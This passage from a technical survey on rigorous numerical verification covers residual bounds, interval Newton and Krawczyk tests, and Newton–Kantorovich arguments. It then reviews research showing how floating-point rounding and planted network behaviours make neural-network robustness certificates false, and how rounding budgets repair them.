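‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̂)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖).

The condition ‖I − RA‖ < 1 also implies that there is exactly one solution. If A were singular, some non-zero v would satisfy Av = 0. Then (I − RA)v would equal v, which is impossible when ‖I − RA‖ < 1.

This argument does not depend on how x̂ and R were obtained. Rump stresses that R can be any matrix and that its quality needs no separate check. In the equation 3x = 1, with x̂ = 0.33 and the crude inverse R = 0.4, the residual is 0.01 and 1 − 3R is −0.2, so the error is at most 0.004/0.8 = 0.005. The true error is 0.0033. A poor R can make the test fail but cannot produce a false bound. With R = 0.7, for example, the test fails because 1 − 3R is −1.1.

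For Kahan's two equations, if R is the exact inverse of A, then I − RA is zero and the bound becomes ‖Rr‖ = 1.513, which is the true error in y. A checker that had to confirm three correct decimals would reject the answer despite its tiny residual. Adding Rr to the computed answer (0.9911, −0.4870) gives the exact solution (2, −2).

Alan Turing used a residual in this way in 1948. As Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, recount, he distinguished the accuracy of an answer already computed from the accuracy to expect of a method, and he bounded the error of a computed inverse B through I − AB. According to Kahan, the paper lay unnoticed for several years, until Wilkinson began publishing his error analyses. Kahan's own version for a computed inverse Z is

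‖A⁻¹ − Z‖ ≤ ‖Z‖ρ / (1 − ρ), with ρ = ‖I − AZ‖ < 1.

Users often want a relative error instead. Fountoulakis and colleagues bound it by the condition number of BA times ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖/‖Bb‖, where the norm measures a vector's length rather than its largest entry. If I − BA has norm at most δ < 1, that condition number is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which is about 1.22 for δ = 0.1. The checker then needs upper bounds on the condition number and ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖, and a lower bound on ‖Bb‖.

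All these quantities need bounds that hold despite rounding. Rump computes RA − I in both rounding directions. The program keeps the larger absolute value for each entry, then sums each row with upward rounding. If the largest sum is below 1, A has an inverse. Computing I − RA instead of RA − I would invalidate the proof, because a lower bound on I − RA requires an upper bound on RA. To compute the final error bound, the program rounds the numerator up, the denominator down and the quotient up.

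The residual b − Ax̂ is hard to compute accurately because b and Ax̂ nearly cancel. Extra precision helps, and programs can get it on ordinary hardware. An algorithm that Donald Knuth published in 1969 uses six floating-point operations to return both the rounded sum of two numbers and the exact rounding error. For 2⁵³ and 1, it returns a rounded sum of 2⁵³ and an error of 1. Programs that collect these errors can compute residuals about as accurately as if they worked in quadruple precision.

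### Interval Newton and Krawczyk tests

In a nonlinear equation f(x) = 0 the slope varies, so the checker needs bounds on the slope over a whole interval. Newton's method replaces a guess m with m − f(m)/f′(m). The *interval Newton* test keeps m as a single number inside an interval X and replaces the slope with an enclosure of all slopes on X:

N(X) = m − f(m)/f′(X).

For x² = 2, let X = [1.41, 1.42] and m = 1.415. Then f(m) = 1.415² − 2 = 0.002225 and f′(X) = 2X = [2.82, 2.84]. The quotient lies between 0.000783 and 0.000790, and

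N(X) ⊂ [1.414210, 1.414217].

One evaluation has reduced the width from 0.01 to 0.000007. A second, starting from the new interval, reduces it to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Unlike in the naive interval iteration for √2, X enters only through the slope, and the small number f(m) multiplies the uncertainty in the slope.

Because N(X) lies inside X, this calculation also proves that a root exists. Let X = [a, b], and suppose that the slopes on X are all positive. By the mean value theorem, f(a) = f(m) + s(a − m) for some slope s in f′(X). This equals s(a − n), where n = m − f(m)/s is a point of N(X). Since N(X) lies in X, n is at least a, so f(a) ≤ 0. The same argument at the other end gives f(b) ≥ 0, so f has a root in X because it is continuous. It has only one because it is increasing on X.

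The mean value theorem also shows that any root in X must lie in N(X). If the two intervals have no point in common, X contains no root. If they merely overlap, the test proves nothing about existence, but the program can continue with the overlap.

With several unknowns, f′(X) becomes a matrix of intervals, and dividing by it means solving linear equations with uncertain coefficients. The *Krawczyk test* avoids this by using one fixed approximate inverse R of the matrix of derivatives at m. It computes

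K(X) = m − Rf(m) + (I − Rf′(X))(X − m).

If K(X) lies strictly inside X, then X contains exactly one solution. Rump describes Krawczyk's 1969 work as a way to narrow intervals already known to contain a solution, and credits Moore with turning such formulas into existence tests in 1977. Kashiwagi credits the method to both Krawczyk and Kahan, who contributed to it in 1968.

Kashiwagi demonstrates the test on x₁² + x₂² = 1 and x₁ = x₂, with both unknowns in [0.6, 0.8]. At the midpoint (0.7, 0.7), f is (−0.02, 0). He takes R with rows (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, −0.5), which moves the centre to 0.708 in each coordinate. Every entry of I − Rf′(X) is [−0.14, 0.02] and every entry of X − m is [−0.1, 0.1], so the last term of K(X) is at most 0.028 in absolute value. K(X) is therefore [0.680, 0.736] for both unknowns, strictly inside [0.6, 0.8]. The solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071.

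The proof uses the function g(x) = x − Rf(x), which satisfies g(x) = x at every solution of f(x) = 0. By the mean value theorem, K(X) contains g(x) for every x in X, so g maps the box into itself. If m is the midpoint of X and K(X) is narrower than X in every coordinate, then g brings any two points of the box closer together, with each coordinate measured in units of the box's width. By the contraction mapping theorem, repeated application of g then converges to a single point where g(x) = x. The same inequality on the widths implies that R is invertible, so this point solves f(x) = 0.

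To get a good box for the test, Kashiwagi starts from an approximate solution c and extends the box in each direction by 2‖Rf(c)‖, twice the size of the Newton correction. The correction is usually close to the true error, so doubling it leaves some margin.

Rump instead repeats the calculation, using each result as the next box. This can fail even when every box contains the solution. In his example the solution is 0, and each step multiplies the interval by −0.6. From [−1, 2] the next intervals are [−1.2, 0.6] and [−0.36, 0.72]. The intervals keep shrinking, but none lies inside the one before it. *Epsilon-inflation* fixes this by widening the box slightly before each step. Rump also encloses the difference between the true and the approximate solution rather than the solution itself, which usually gives better bounds.

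To find every solution in a region, a program can combine the Krawczyk test with an exclusion test. The exclusion test shows that a box contains no solution if an interval evaluation of f over the box excludes 0. The program halves each box that neither test settles. A solution on a shared face of two boxes, or two solutions very close together, can keep the process from finishing.

### The Newton–Kantorovich argument

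A related test replaces the box with a ball around the approximate solution and summarises the problem in three numbers. It goes back to Leonid Kantorovich's work on Newton's method in the 1940s. Let x̄ be the approximate solution, and choose an approximate inverse R of the derivative at x̄. The checker proves three bounds:

- Y is at least ‖Rf(x̄)‖, the size of the correction.
- Z₁ is at least ‖I − Rf′(x̄)‖, the error in the approximate inverse.
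- Z₂ bounds the change in the derivative, so that ‖R(f′(x) − f′(x̄))‖ ≤ Z₂‖x − x̄‖ near x̄.

Within distance s of x̄, the function g(x) = x − Rf(x) changes distances by a factor of at most Z₁ + Z₂s. It moves x̄ itself by at most Y. It therefore maps the ball of radius s into itself, and contracts it, if

p(s) = Z₂s² − (1 − Z₁)s + Y < 0.

The condition p(s) < 0 means that Y + (Z₁ + Z₂s)s < s, which also forces Z₁ + Z₂s < 1. In computer-assisted proofs, p is called a *radii polynomial*. A suitable s exists if Z₁ < 1 and 4YZ₂ < (1 − Z₁)², so a very accurate x̄ can compensate for a strongly nonlinear equation.

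For x² = 2 with x̄ = 1.415 and R = 0.353, the three numbers are about 0.000785, 0.00101 and 0.706. The polynomial is negative at s = 0.00079, which proves that a root lies within 0.00079 of 1.415. It is still negative at s = 1.41, so that root is the only one within 1.41 of 1.415.

For polynomial equations, Stephen Smale's *alpha theory* obtains similar guarantees from derivatives at one point. Let β be the length of the Newton step there, and let γ be the largest value, over k ≥ 2, of

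‖f′(x)⁻¹ f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)/k!‖^(1/(k−1)).

If α = βγ is below (13 − 3√17)/4 ≈ 0.1577, Newton's method started at x converges quadratically to a true solution within 2β of x. A polynomial has only finitely many non-zero derivatives, so γ is computable, or at least easy to bound. For x² = 2 at 1.415, β is about 0.00079 and γ is 1/2.83, so α is about 0.00028. If the coefficients and the point are rational, the checker can avoid rounding by working with fractions.

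The Newton–Kantorovich argument also works when the unknown is a function, if the space of functions is complete, meaning that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. This lets a finite computation prove that a differential equation has an exact solution. Gómez-Serrano divides such proofs into two steps. Mathematicians first reduce the theorem to a list of inequalities, and a computer then checks them rigorously.

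Suppose the unknown u is periodic, so that an infinite list of Fourier coefficients describes it. Ordinary software finds approximate values for the coefficients up to frequency N, and the candidate x̄ consists of these values, with all other coefficients equal to zero. If the equation contains only derivatives and products such as u², substituting x̄ into it produces finitely many non-zero coefficients, and interval arithmetic can bound all of them.

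The approximate inverse must act on infinitely many coefficients, so it uses a computed matrix for frequencies up to N and a formula for the rest. For the operator −u″ + qu, the second derivative multiplies the coefficient at frequency k by k², so dividing by k² is nearly the right inverse when k is large. If the absolute values of q's Fourier coefficients add up to 10, the remaining error among frequencies above N is at most 10/(N + 1)², a *tail bound* that is less than 0.01 for N = 31. Similar estimates cover terms that connect low frequencies with high ones. These bounds, together with the norm of a finite matrix, give Z₁.

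The tail bound accounts for the discretisation error, so a valid function-space test could not accept the lopsided solution in Rump's Emden example.

Dahne and Gómez-Serrano (2022), in *Highest Cusped Waves for the Burgers-Hilbert equation*, use a version of this argument for a wave with a sharp crest. They write the solution as u₀ + wv, where u₀ is an explicit approximation, w is a chosen weight and v is unknown. The equation becomes

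(I − T)v = −F − Nv²,

where T is a linear operator, F measures how far u₀ is from solving the equation, and N multiplies the nonlinear term. Let D, δ and n be the norms of T, F and N. If D < 1, inverting I − T multiplies sizes by at most 1/(1 − D). A v of size at most ε therefore leads to a new v of size at most (δ + nε²)/(1 − D). Requiring this to equal ε gives a quadratic equation for ε, which has a suitable solution when

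δ < (1 − D)²/(4n).

They also show that the map is a contraction for this ε. The weight makes T small enough that they don't need to compute a matrix as an approximate inverse. The inequality takes one line to check, but the bounds that enter it are hard to prove. δ is the maximum of a function that peaks near x = 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, where sampling on a grid would be unlikely to find it.

### Contents and cost of a certificate

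For linear equations, a certificate can consist of x̂, R and the claimed error bound. The checker takes A and b from the specification and computes the residual and I − RA itself. For nonlinear equations, the certificate also contains the box or the radius, and the checker computes its own bounds on the derivatives. In a function space, the certificate also needs N, a description of how R acts on high frequencies, and a proof of the formulas for the tail bounds. Those formulas belong to the trusted base unless a proof assistant checks them.

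R is optional, because the checker can compute it with any unverified routine. Supplying it saves only about a third of the work. Ordinary elimination for n equations takes about a third as many operations as one n × n matrix product. Enclosing RA takes two products, so checking takes about six times as much work as solving when R is supplied, and about nine times as much when the checker computes it. Rump measured ratios between 6.4 and 7.7 for systems of 100 to 2000 equations, somewhat below nine because matrix multiplication uses the hardware so efficiently.

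Kahan made a similar complaint in 1966. If Z comes from an elimination program with a known error analysis, the user can predict a bound on I − AZ without computing that matrix. If the method is unknown, he sees no better way than to compute I − AZ, which takes almost as much work as finding the inverse. He also warns that I − AZ and I − ZA can differ greatly in size. Rump's method uses I − RA, which is likely to be small for suitably computed inverses, even when A is ill-conditioned.

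For a single linear system, such a certificate mainly reduces what the user has to trust. It doesn't reduce the work, and it fits poorly with McConnell and colleagues' requirement that checking be trivial. Nonlinear problems can be more favourable, because finding a good approximation may take many steps and only the final one has to be checked. Rump solved a discretised differential equation with 2000 unknowns, first with MATLAB's standard solver and then with his verification routine. The verification routine took 11% as long as the standard solver and gave bounds with relative errors below 10⁻¹⁵, while the standard solver's median error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Rump calls this speed untypical. His routine runs its own Newton iteration, which happened to work better on this problem.

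Size is another obstacle. In many large systems in science and engineering, A is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero, and programs use this to save time and memory. The inverse usually has few zeros, so the approximate inverse R may not fit in memory. Rump had good methods for symmetric positive definite matrices, a common special class, but in 2010 he still listed general sparse systems as a major open problem. Some problems allow certificates that need no approximate inverse, such as dual bounds in optimisation or the Prager–Synge theorem for certain differential equations.

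If the entries of A and b are intervals, one successful check also proves a bound for every system with coefficients in those intervals. Rump compared this with random sampling for 100 equations. The solutions from 10,000 samples typically spanned only 27% of the width of the verified enclosure, and sampling took about a thousand times as much computation as verification. In separate tests with coefficient uncertainties of about one part in a million, the verified enclosures were at most about 5% wider than necessary. The gap in the sampling experiment is therefore probably due mostly to samples that missed the extreme cases.

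### Singular and nearly singular problems

All these tests rely on an invertible derivative, which a double root does not have. For example, f(x) = (x − 1)² has slope 0 at its root, so on any interval with 1 in its interior, the interval Newton test would have to divide by an interval containing 0. Better software cannot remove this difficulty completely, because adding 10⁻³⁰ to f leaves no real root and subtracting 10⁻³⁰ creates two. A test whose conclusion holds despite small errors in f therefore cannot prove that f has exactly one real root.

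A calculation with error bounds can prove that a matrix is invertible but never that it is singular, because every singular matrix has invertible matrices arbitrarily close to it. Rump states the general principle that verification methods solve well-posed problems, whose solution is unique and changes continuously with the data. Exact arithmetic on integers or fractions does not have this limit, since it introduces no errors.

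*Deflation* adds unknowns and equations to make a multiple root an ordinary one. For a double root, the program solves

f(x) − ε = 0 and f′(x) = 0

for x and ε together. For (x − 1)², the solution is x = 1, ε = 0, and the matrix of derivatives there has determinant 2, so the Krawczyk test works. But the conclusion is weaker than one might want. The test encloses ε in a tiny interval around 0, which proves that some slightly shifted function f − ε has a double root. It does not prove that f has one.

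Another approach leaves f unchanged and proves that a small disc in the complex plane contains exactly k roots, counted with multiplicity. The disc may contain one k-fold root or several distinct roots. Rump tried both approaches on powers of g, the function he used to test range bounds, which has a root near 0.82. He expanded the powers into long sums so that the program could not read off the multiplicity.

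| Multiplicity | Largest shift of the function that has a multiple root | Radius of the disc containing all roots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | no result | no result |

For multiplicity 3 and above, the shift also includes terms in x and its powers, and the table gives the bound on the largest coefficient. Rump shows that the discs are not far from the best possible, although they look large for double precision. If f behaves like (x − c)ᵏ near its root, an error of size η in f can move the roots by about η^(1/k). An error of 10⁻¹⁶ can therefore move a double root by 10⁻⁸ and a fourfold root by 10⁻⁴. The rounding errors in his expanded sums are larger than 10⁻¹⁶.

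Severely ill-conditioned problems have a unique solution, but the computer may lack the precision to prove it. In double precision, a condition number of 10ᵏ leaves about 16 − k correct digits. Rump's routine follows this rule on random systems until ‖I − RA‖ or a similar quantity becomes too large. With a condition number of 10¹⁴, it returned bounds for 1000 equations and failed for 2000. Such a failure does not prove that the system lacks a solution.

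Carrying more digits often solves the problem. Kahan advises carrying at least one extra decimal digit for each power of ten in the condition number. He also considered improving Z, a computed inverse of A, by replacing it with Z + Z(I − AZ). On his computer, repeating the elimination in double precision usually took less work and gave more correct digits.

A computed inverse can be useful even when all its digits are wrong. *Inversion of Extremely Ill-Conditioned Matrices* considers a matrix A whose computed inverse R differs from the true one by about 47 orders of magnitude. Adding a Newton correction does not improve R, because Newton's method for the inverse converges only from a nearby starting point. But RA is still better conditioned than A. The algorithm computes RA with extra precision, multiplies R by an approximate inverse of that product, and repeats these steps until the result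 is good enough for the ordinary test. Only certain products and sums need extra precision, but the number of digits they require grows with the condition number.

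## Experiments on rounding errors in neural-network certificates

A test such as ‖I − RA‖ < 1 counts as a proof only if the program also bounds its own rounding errors. Several programs that certify neural networks left this step out, and researchers have found inputs for which the programs' certificates are false.

The certified claim is usually *robustness*. An image classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Its answer for an image x is robust at radius ε if every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x. There are too many such inputs to test one by one, so a program has to prove the claim, and it normally treats the network as a function on real numbers.

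Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes two ways rounding can make such a certificate false. The program that issues the certificate may round its calculations in the wrong direction. The network also rounds when it runs, so a correct proof about the network in exact real arithmetic may not hold for the program the user runs.

### A Lipschitz constant of zero

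The simplest certificates use a bound on how fast the scores can change. Suppose that at an input x, the predicted class scores higher than another class by a margin m. This margin has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most Ld. If m > Lε for every other class, the network predicts the same class for every input within ε of x.

The constant L comes from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix W, and a common activation function, ReLU, then replaces negative entries with 0. The *spectral norm* of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and ReLU never moves two vectors further apart. A program can therefore get a valid L for two classes by multiplying together the spectral norms of all layers except the last, then multiplying the result by the length of the difference between the two classes'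 rows in the last matrix.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a certifier of this kind in 2021. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a network with two weights on which it fails. The network takes one number x and returns the scores tx and −tx, where t = 2⁻¹²⁶ (about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸) is the smallest positive number that single precision stores at full precision. Positive inputs belong to the first class and negative inputs to the second. The margin changes at the rate 2t, so the correct Lipschitz constant is about 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the certifier returned 0.

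Tobler and colleagues attribute the zero to floating-point imprecision without tracing it further, but *underflow*, the rounding of a very small result to zero, would explain it. To find the length of a vector, a program squares the entries, adds them and takes the square root. Here the vector has one entry:

1. The difference between the weights is t − (−t) = 2t = 2⁻¹²⁵, which single precision represents exactly.
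2. The square of this number is 2⁻²⁵⁰, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶.
3. The smallest positive single-precision number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square rounds to 0.
4. The square root of 0 is 0.

The unit roundoff gives no protection for results this close to zero.

At x = 1 the margin is 2t. The correct test, 2t > 2tε, certifies every radius below 1, and at distance 1 the two scores tie. With L = 0 the test becomes 2t > 0, which is true for every ε, so the certifier would accept a radius of 2 even though the input −1, at distance 2, belongs to the other class.

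Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, and for the same network it gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹². This bound is sound but about 3 × 10²⁶ times larger than necessary. The excess probably comes from the square-root routine, which starts at 1 and stops when a step changes the estimate by no more than 10⁻¹¹. When the root is tiny, each step roughly halves the estimate, so the routine would stop at 2⁻³⁷, or about 7.276 × 10⁻¹². Stopping early is safe because the estimates approach the root from above.

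Nobody would deploy a network with such weights, and ordinary programming mistakes in the 2021 certifier were a more serious problem. A faulty rescaling step made the certifier report that one network was correct and robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Tobler and colleagues found inputs that refuted the certificates for 8,682 images.

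Its method of estimating spectral norms, power iteration, would be unsafe even in exact arithmetic, because the estimates approach the true norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use *Gram iteration*, whose estimates approach it from above. Gram iteration relies on two facts. The spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of that of W, and no matrix's spectral norm exceeds the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the second fact gives a first bound of √2 ≈ 1.414. One round of Gram iteration reduces this to the fourth root of 2, about 1.189, and twelve rounds reduce it to 1.0001.

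### Attacks on verifiers from 2020 to 2024

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which in principle either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify uses a double-precision optimisation solver, while the networks in the experiment ran in single precision.

They took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched the certified region for an input that the running network would classify differently. They tested five standard implementations of each network, which gave 320 cases, and found such an input in 82. One fast implementation, based on the Winograd algorithm, makes larger rounding errors than the others, and the search succeeded in 32 of its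 64 cases. For each of the other four, it succeeded in between 8 and 18 cases.

A complete verifier is vulnerable near the boundary because its analysis leaves no margin for rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, uses looser bounds and sometimes returns no result. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. Looser bounds alone do not rule out false certificates, however. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five implementations.

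Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, planted a hidden behaviour in a network and exploited rounding in a verifier's optimisation solver so that the verifier certified the network as robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested this network on more verifiers. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the hidden behaviour, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and the double-precision versions of CROWN detected it. Szász and colleagues explain that the network affects only verifiers that rely on some form of optimisation.

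*Randomised smoothing* has a similar problem. The program adds random noise separately to many copies of the image and returns the class the network picks most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network picks this class with probability p > 1/2, the answer is robust at radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

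The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes that the noise can take any real value, so that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap smoothly. But a computer rounds the sum of image and noise, and the set of sums it can produce may depend on the image. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives a simple example in which the method certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an input at distance 0.8 is classified differently. The paper also proposes a sound version of the method that runs at almost the same speed.

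Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) studied certifiers in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that compute, for each input, a radius within which the network's classification should not change. Rounding can make the computed radius larger than the true one, and they found inputs at distances between the two radii that the network classified differently. Outward rounding fixes this error by always rounding the radius down, so the computed radius cannot exceed the true one.

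### Ideal and deployed networks

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the ideal network, computed with real numbers, and *practically sound* if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. A verifier that uses outward rounding can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the deployed network's output depends on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together.

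A sum of three numbers shows how a verifier's interval can exclude a network's computed output. In double precision, a verifier that evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 with outward rounding gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact sum. A network that evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gets 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have enclosed 2⁵³ + 1 in [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the final sum in [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum and the network's output.

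Szász and colleagues prove that interval evaluation is practically sound when the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order as the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier needs an order that gives the smallest possible result for the lower bound and one that gives the largest for the upper bound. Sorting the numbers in decreasing order or by absolute value does not always give the smallest result. They suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is. More precise verifiers based on polyhedra or affine arithmetic have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they give the same bounds as interval arithmetic or slightly wider ones.

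To test verifiers in practice, researchers built MNIST networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. One type responded to the precision of the arithmetic, and three responded to the order of additions. When the planted behaviour was active, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. One network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had 0.11% accuracy when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received batches of ten.

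The order-dependent networks were tested in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Ten configurations of well-known verifiers were then run on the first 100 test images.

| What activates the planted behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of the two formats | 0 of 10 |
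| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The precision result is the most serious, since users often run a network in single precision after verifying it in double. The last row is weaker evidence because none of the eight environments activated that behaviour. The verifiers failed there only by a standard that covers every possible order of additions. Szász and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that the orders a complex system might use are hard to list.

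Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because it would only have proved the claim about the ideal network more precisely. The certificate has the same limitation as Rump's bounds for the grid version of Emden's equation, which were correct, but for a different problem from the intended one.

### How often ordinary certificates are false

Planted behaviours show what is possible when an adversary builds the network. A user with an honestly trained network might reasonably expect rounding errors to be too small to matter, especially since a Lipschitz-based certifier overestimates how fast the margin can change. Murray tested this expectation on the Dafny certifier of Tobler and colleagues, using their three single-precision networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (clothing images). The certifier calculates exactly, so any false certificate must come from rounding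 in the network.

He first asked whether any false certificate existed. Starting from test images, he searched for points very close to the boundary between two classes. He stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each network, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. These counterexamples refute the general claim of soundness but do not affect normal use, because Tobler and colleagues certify these networks at much larger radii (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). When the networks ran in half precision, the counterexamples' radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

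Next, he took every test image that the certifier accepts at the standard radius, roughly 22,500 across the three networks. For each, he searched within that radius for another image, with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, that the network would classify differently. He found none, though the search could have missed some. This result is unsurprising because a certificate can be refuted only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the slack in the test, and the errors in these networks are tiny.

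The data suggest that false certificates are rare for ordinary images and honestly trained single-precision networks. But this depends on the size of the rounding errors, which the certifier never examines. Murray showed this by altering the networks so that large numbers enter the calculation and cancel before the output. The change has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the cancellation leaves much larger rounding errors. In the MNIST network, the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude.

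The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier accepted 9,549 images at radius 0.3, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates, or 0.25%. For the altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, he refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds on the number of false certificates. A user who downloads a network from a stranger therefore cannot assume that its certificates are as reliable as those of honestly trained networks.

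### A budget for rounding errors

Jia and Rinard consider verifying a network at radius 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, to allow for rounding error. They reject this remedy because nothing guarantees that the reduction is large enough. Increasing the Lipschitz constant does not work either. Rounding can change the network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant holds for the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic.

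Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds a separate budget for rounding. Let m(x) be the exact margin at x and m̂(x) the margin that the running network produces. Suppose that the two differ by at most E₀ at the image x and by at most E₁ at any input within ε of x. Then, for every such input x′,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₀.

Combining the three lines gives m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁. If the right-hand side is positive for every other class, the running network gives the same answer throughout the region. For example, with a margin of 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certificate is valid if E₀ + E₁ is below 0.2.

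The certifier computes E₀ and E₁ layer by layer. If the vector entering a layer differs from its ideal value by at most D, the vector leaving it differs by at most αD + β. The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, because the layer can stretch an incoming error as much as any other vector. The term β covers the layer's own rounding and is roughly proportional to n · u, where n is the number of products in each sum and u is the unit roundoff. These bounds hold for any order of additions but assume standard rounding of each operation. The certifier also has to check at every layer that no number overflows.

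The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products. In single precision, n · u (the number of products times the unit roundoff) is about 0.0002. In half precision it is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the numbers being added, and Murray's certifier accepts nothing.

These worst-case bounds are usually far larger than the true errors. Before deployment, the certifier can run the network in double precision and measure how far the single-precision result differs from it at x. Adding the small proven error bound of the double-precision run to this difference gives a valid and much tighter E₀. The certifier can also reduce E₁ by using the actual sizes of the numbers in each layer, taken from the same run.

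### Costs of sound certificates

Murray measured how many test inputs the certifier accepts with and without the rounding budget. Besides the three image networks, he used one network trained on particle-physics data (HIGGS) and two trained on handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST).

| Network | Certified, ignoring rounding in the network | Certified with worst-case budget | Certified with measurements |
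|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network's large loss comes from input vectors that are long relative to the radius ε. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowed change in the margin grows with ε. The input vector's length plus ε is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times ε for the 62-class EMNIST network, so the rounding budget takes up a much larger share of the margin for CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses little.

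The new certifier rejects every false certificate that Murray found earlier. On the altered networks it certifies nothing, so it also rejects thousands of images for which he found no counterexample. This is sound, but users cannot learn from it which of the networks' answers on those images are robust.

Certification takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, but the program has to bound the spectral norms before it can certify the first input. Tobler and colleagues computed these bounds by Gram iteration in exact fractions, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the same iteration in double precision and adds a proven bound on its rounding errors, which takes 5.5 seconds for MNIST and 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10.

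GPUPoly, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, runs on a graphics processor and uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding at every step. It bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the neurons of earlier layers and substitutes these expressions backwards until it reaches the input. To account for rounding when the network itself runs, GPUPoly widens each product by one more floating-point step in both directions. Müller and colleagues state that the result holds for every rounding mode and order of operations, and they report proving robustness for a network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Szász and colleagues tested a CPU version of the same analysis, DeepPoly, but not GPUPoly.

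Murray compared the two approaches by *verified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified. In double precision, allowing for rounding does not lower GPUPoly's verified robust accuracy. In single precision, this figure falls from 97.09% to 90.46% on the MNIST network, and from between 41% and 75% to 0.02% or less on the other four image networks. Murray attributes these drops to GPUPoly's own single-precision arithmetic, whose outward rounding accumulates as the analysis works back to the input, rather than to the allowance for rounding in the network.

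He therefore also tried a more generous version of GPUPoly that does its own arithmetic in double precision and undercounts the network's single-precision errors. It kept 99.6% of its original verified accuracy on MNIST, but only 1.3% to 70% on the other four, because the allowance added to each product accumulates through the layers. Murray's certifier kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the others.

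Murray developed one of the two tools in this comparison. The networks came from a training method that keeps Lipschitz constants small, which probably favours his certifier. But GPUPoly's task was easier in one respect, because it only had to certify a smaller region inside the one used for Murray's certifier. Before he accounted for GPUPoly's single-precision rounding, it had the higher verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 41.26% against 35.95%.

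### What the repaired certificates still assume
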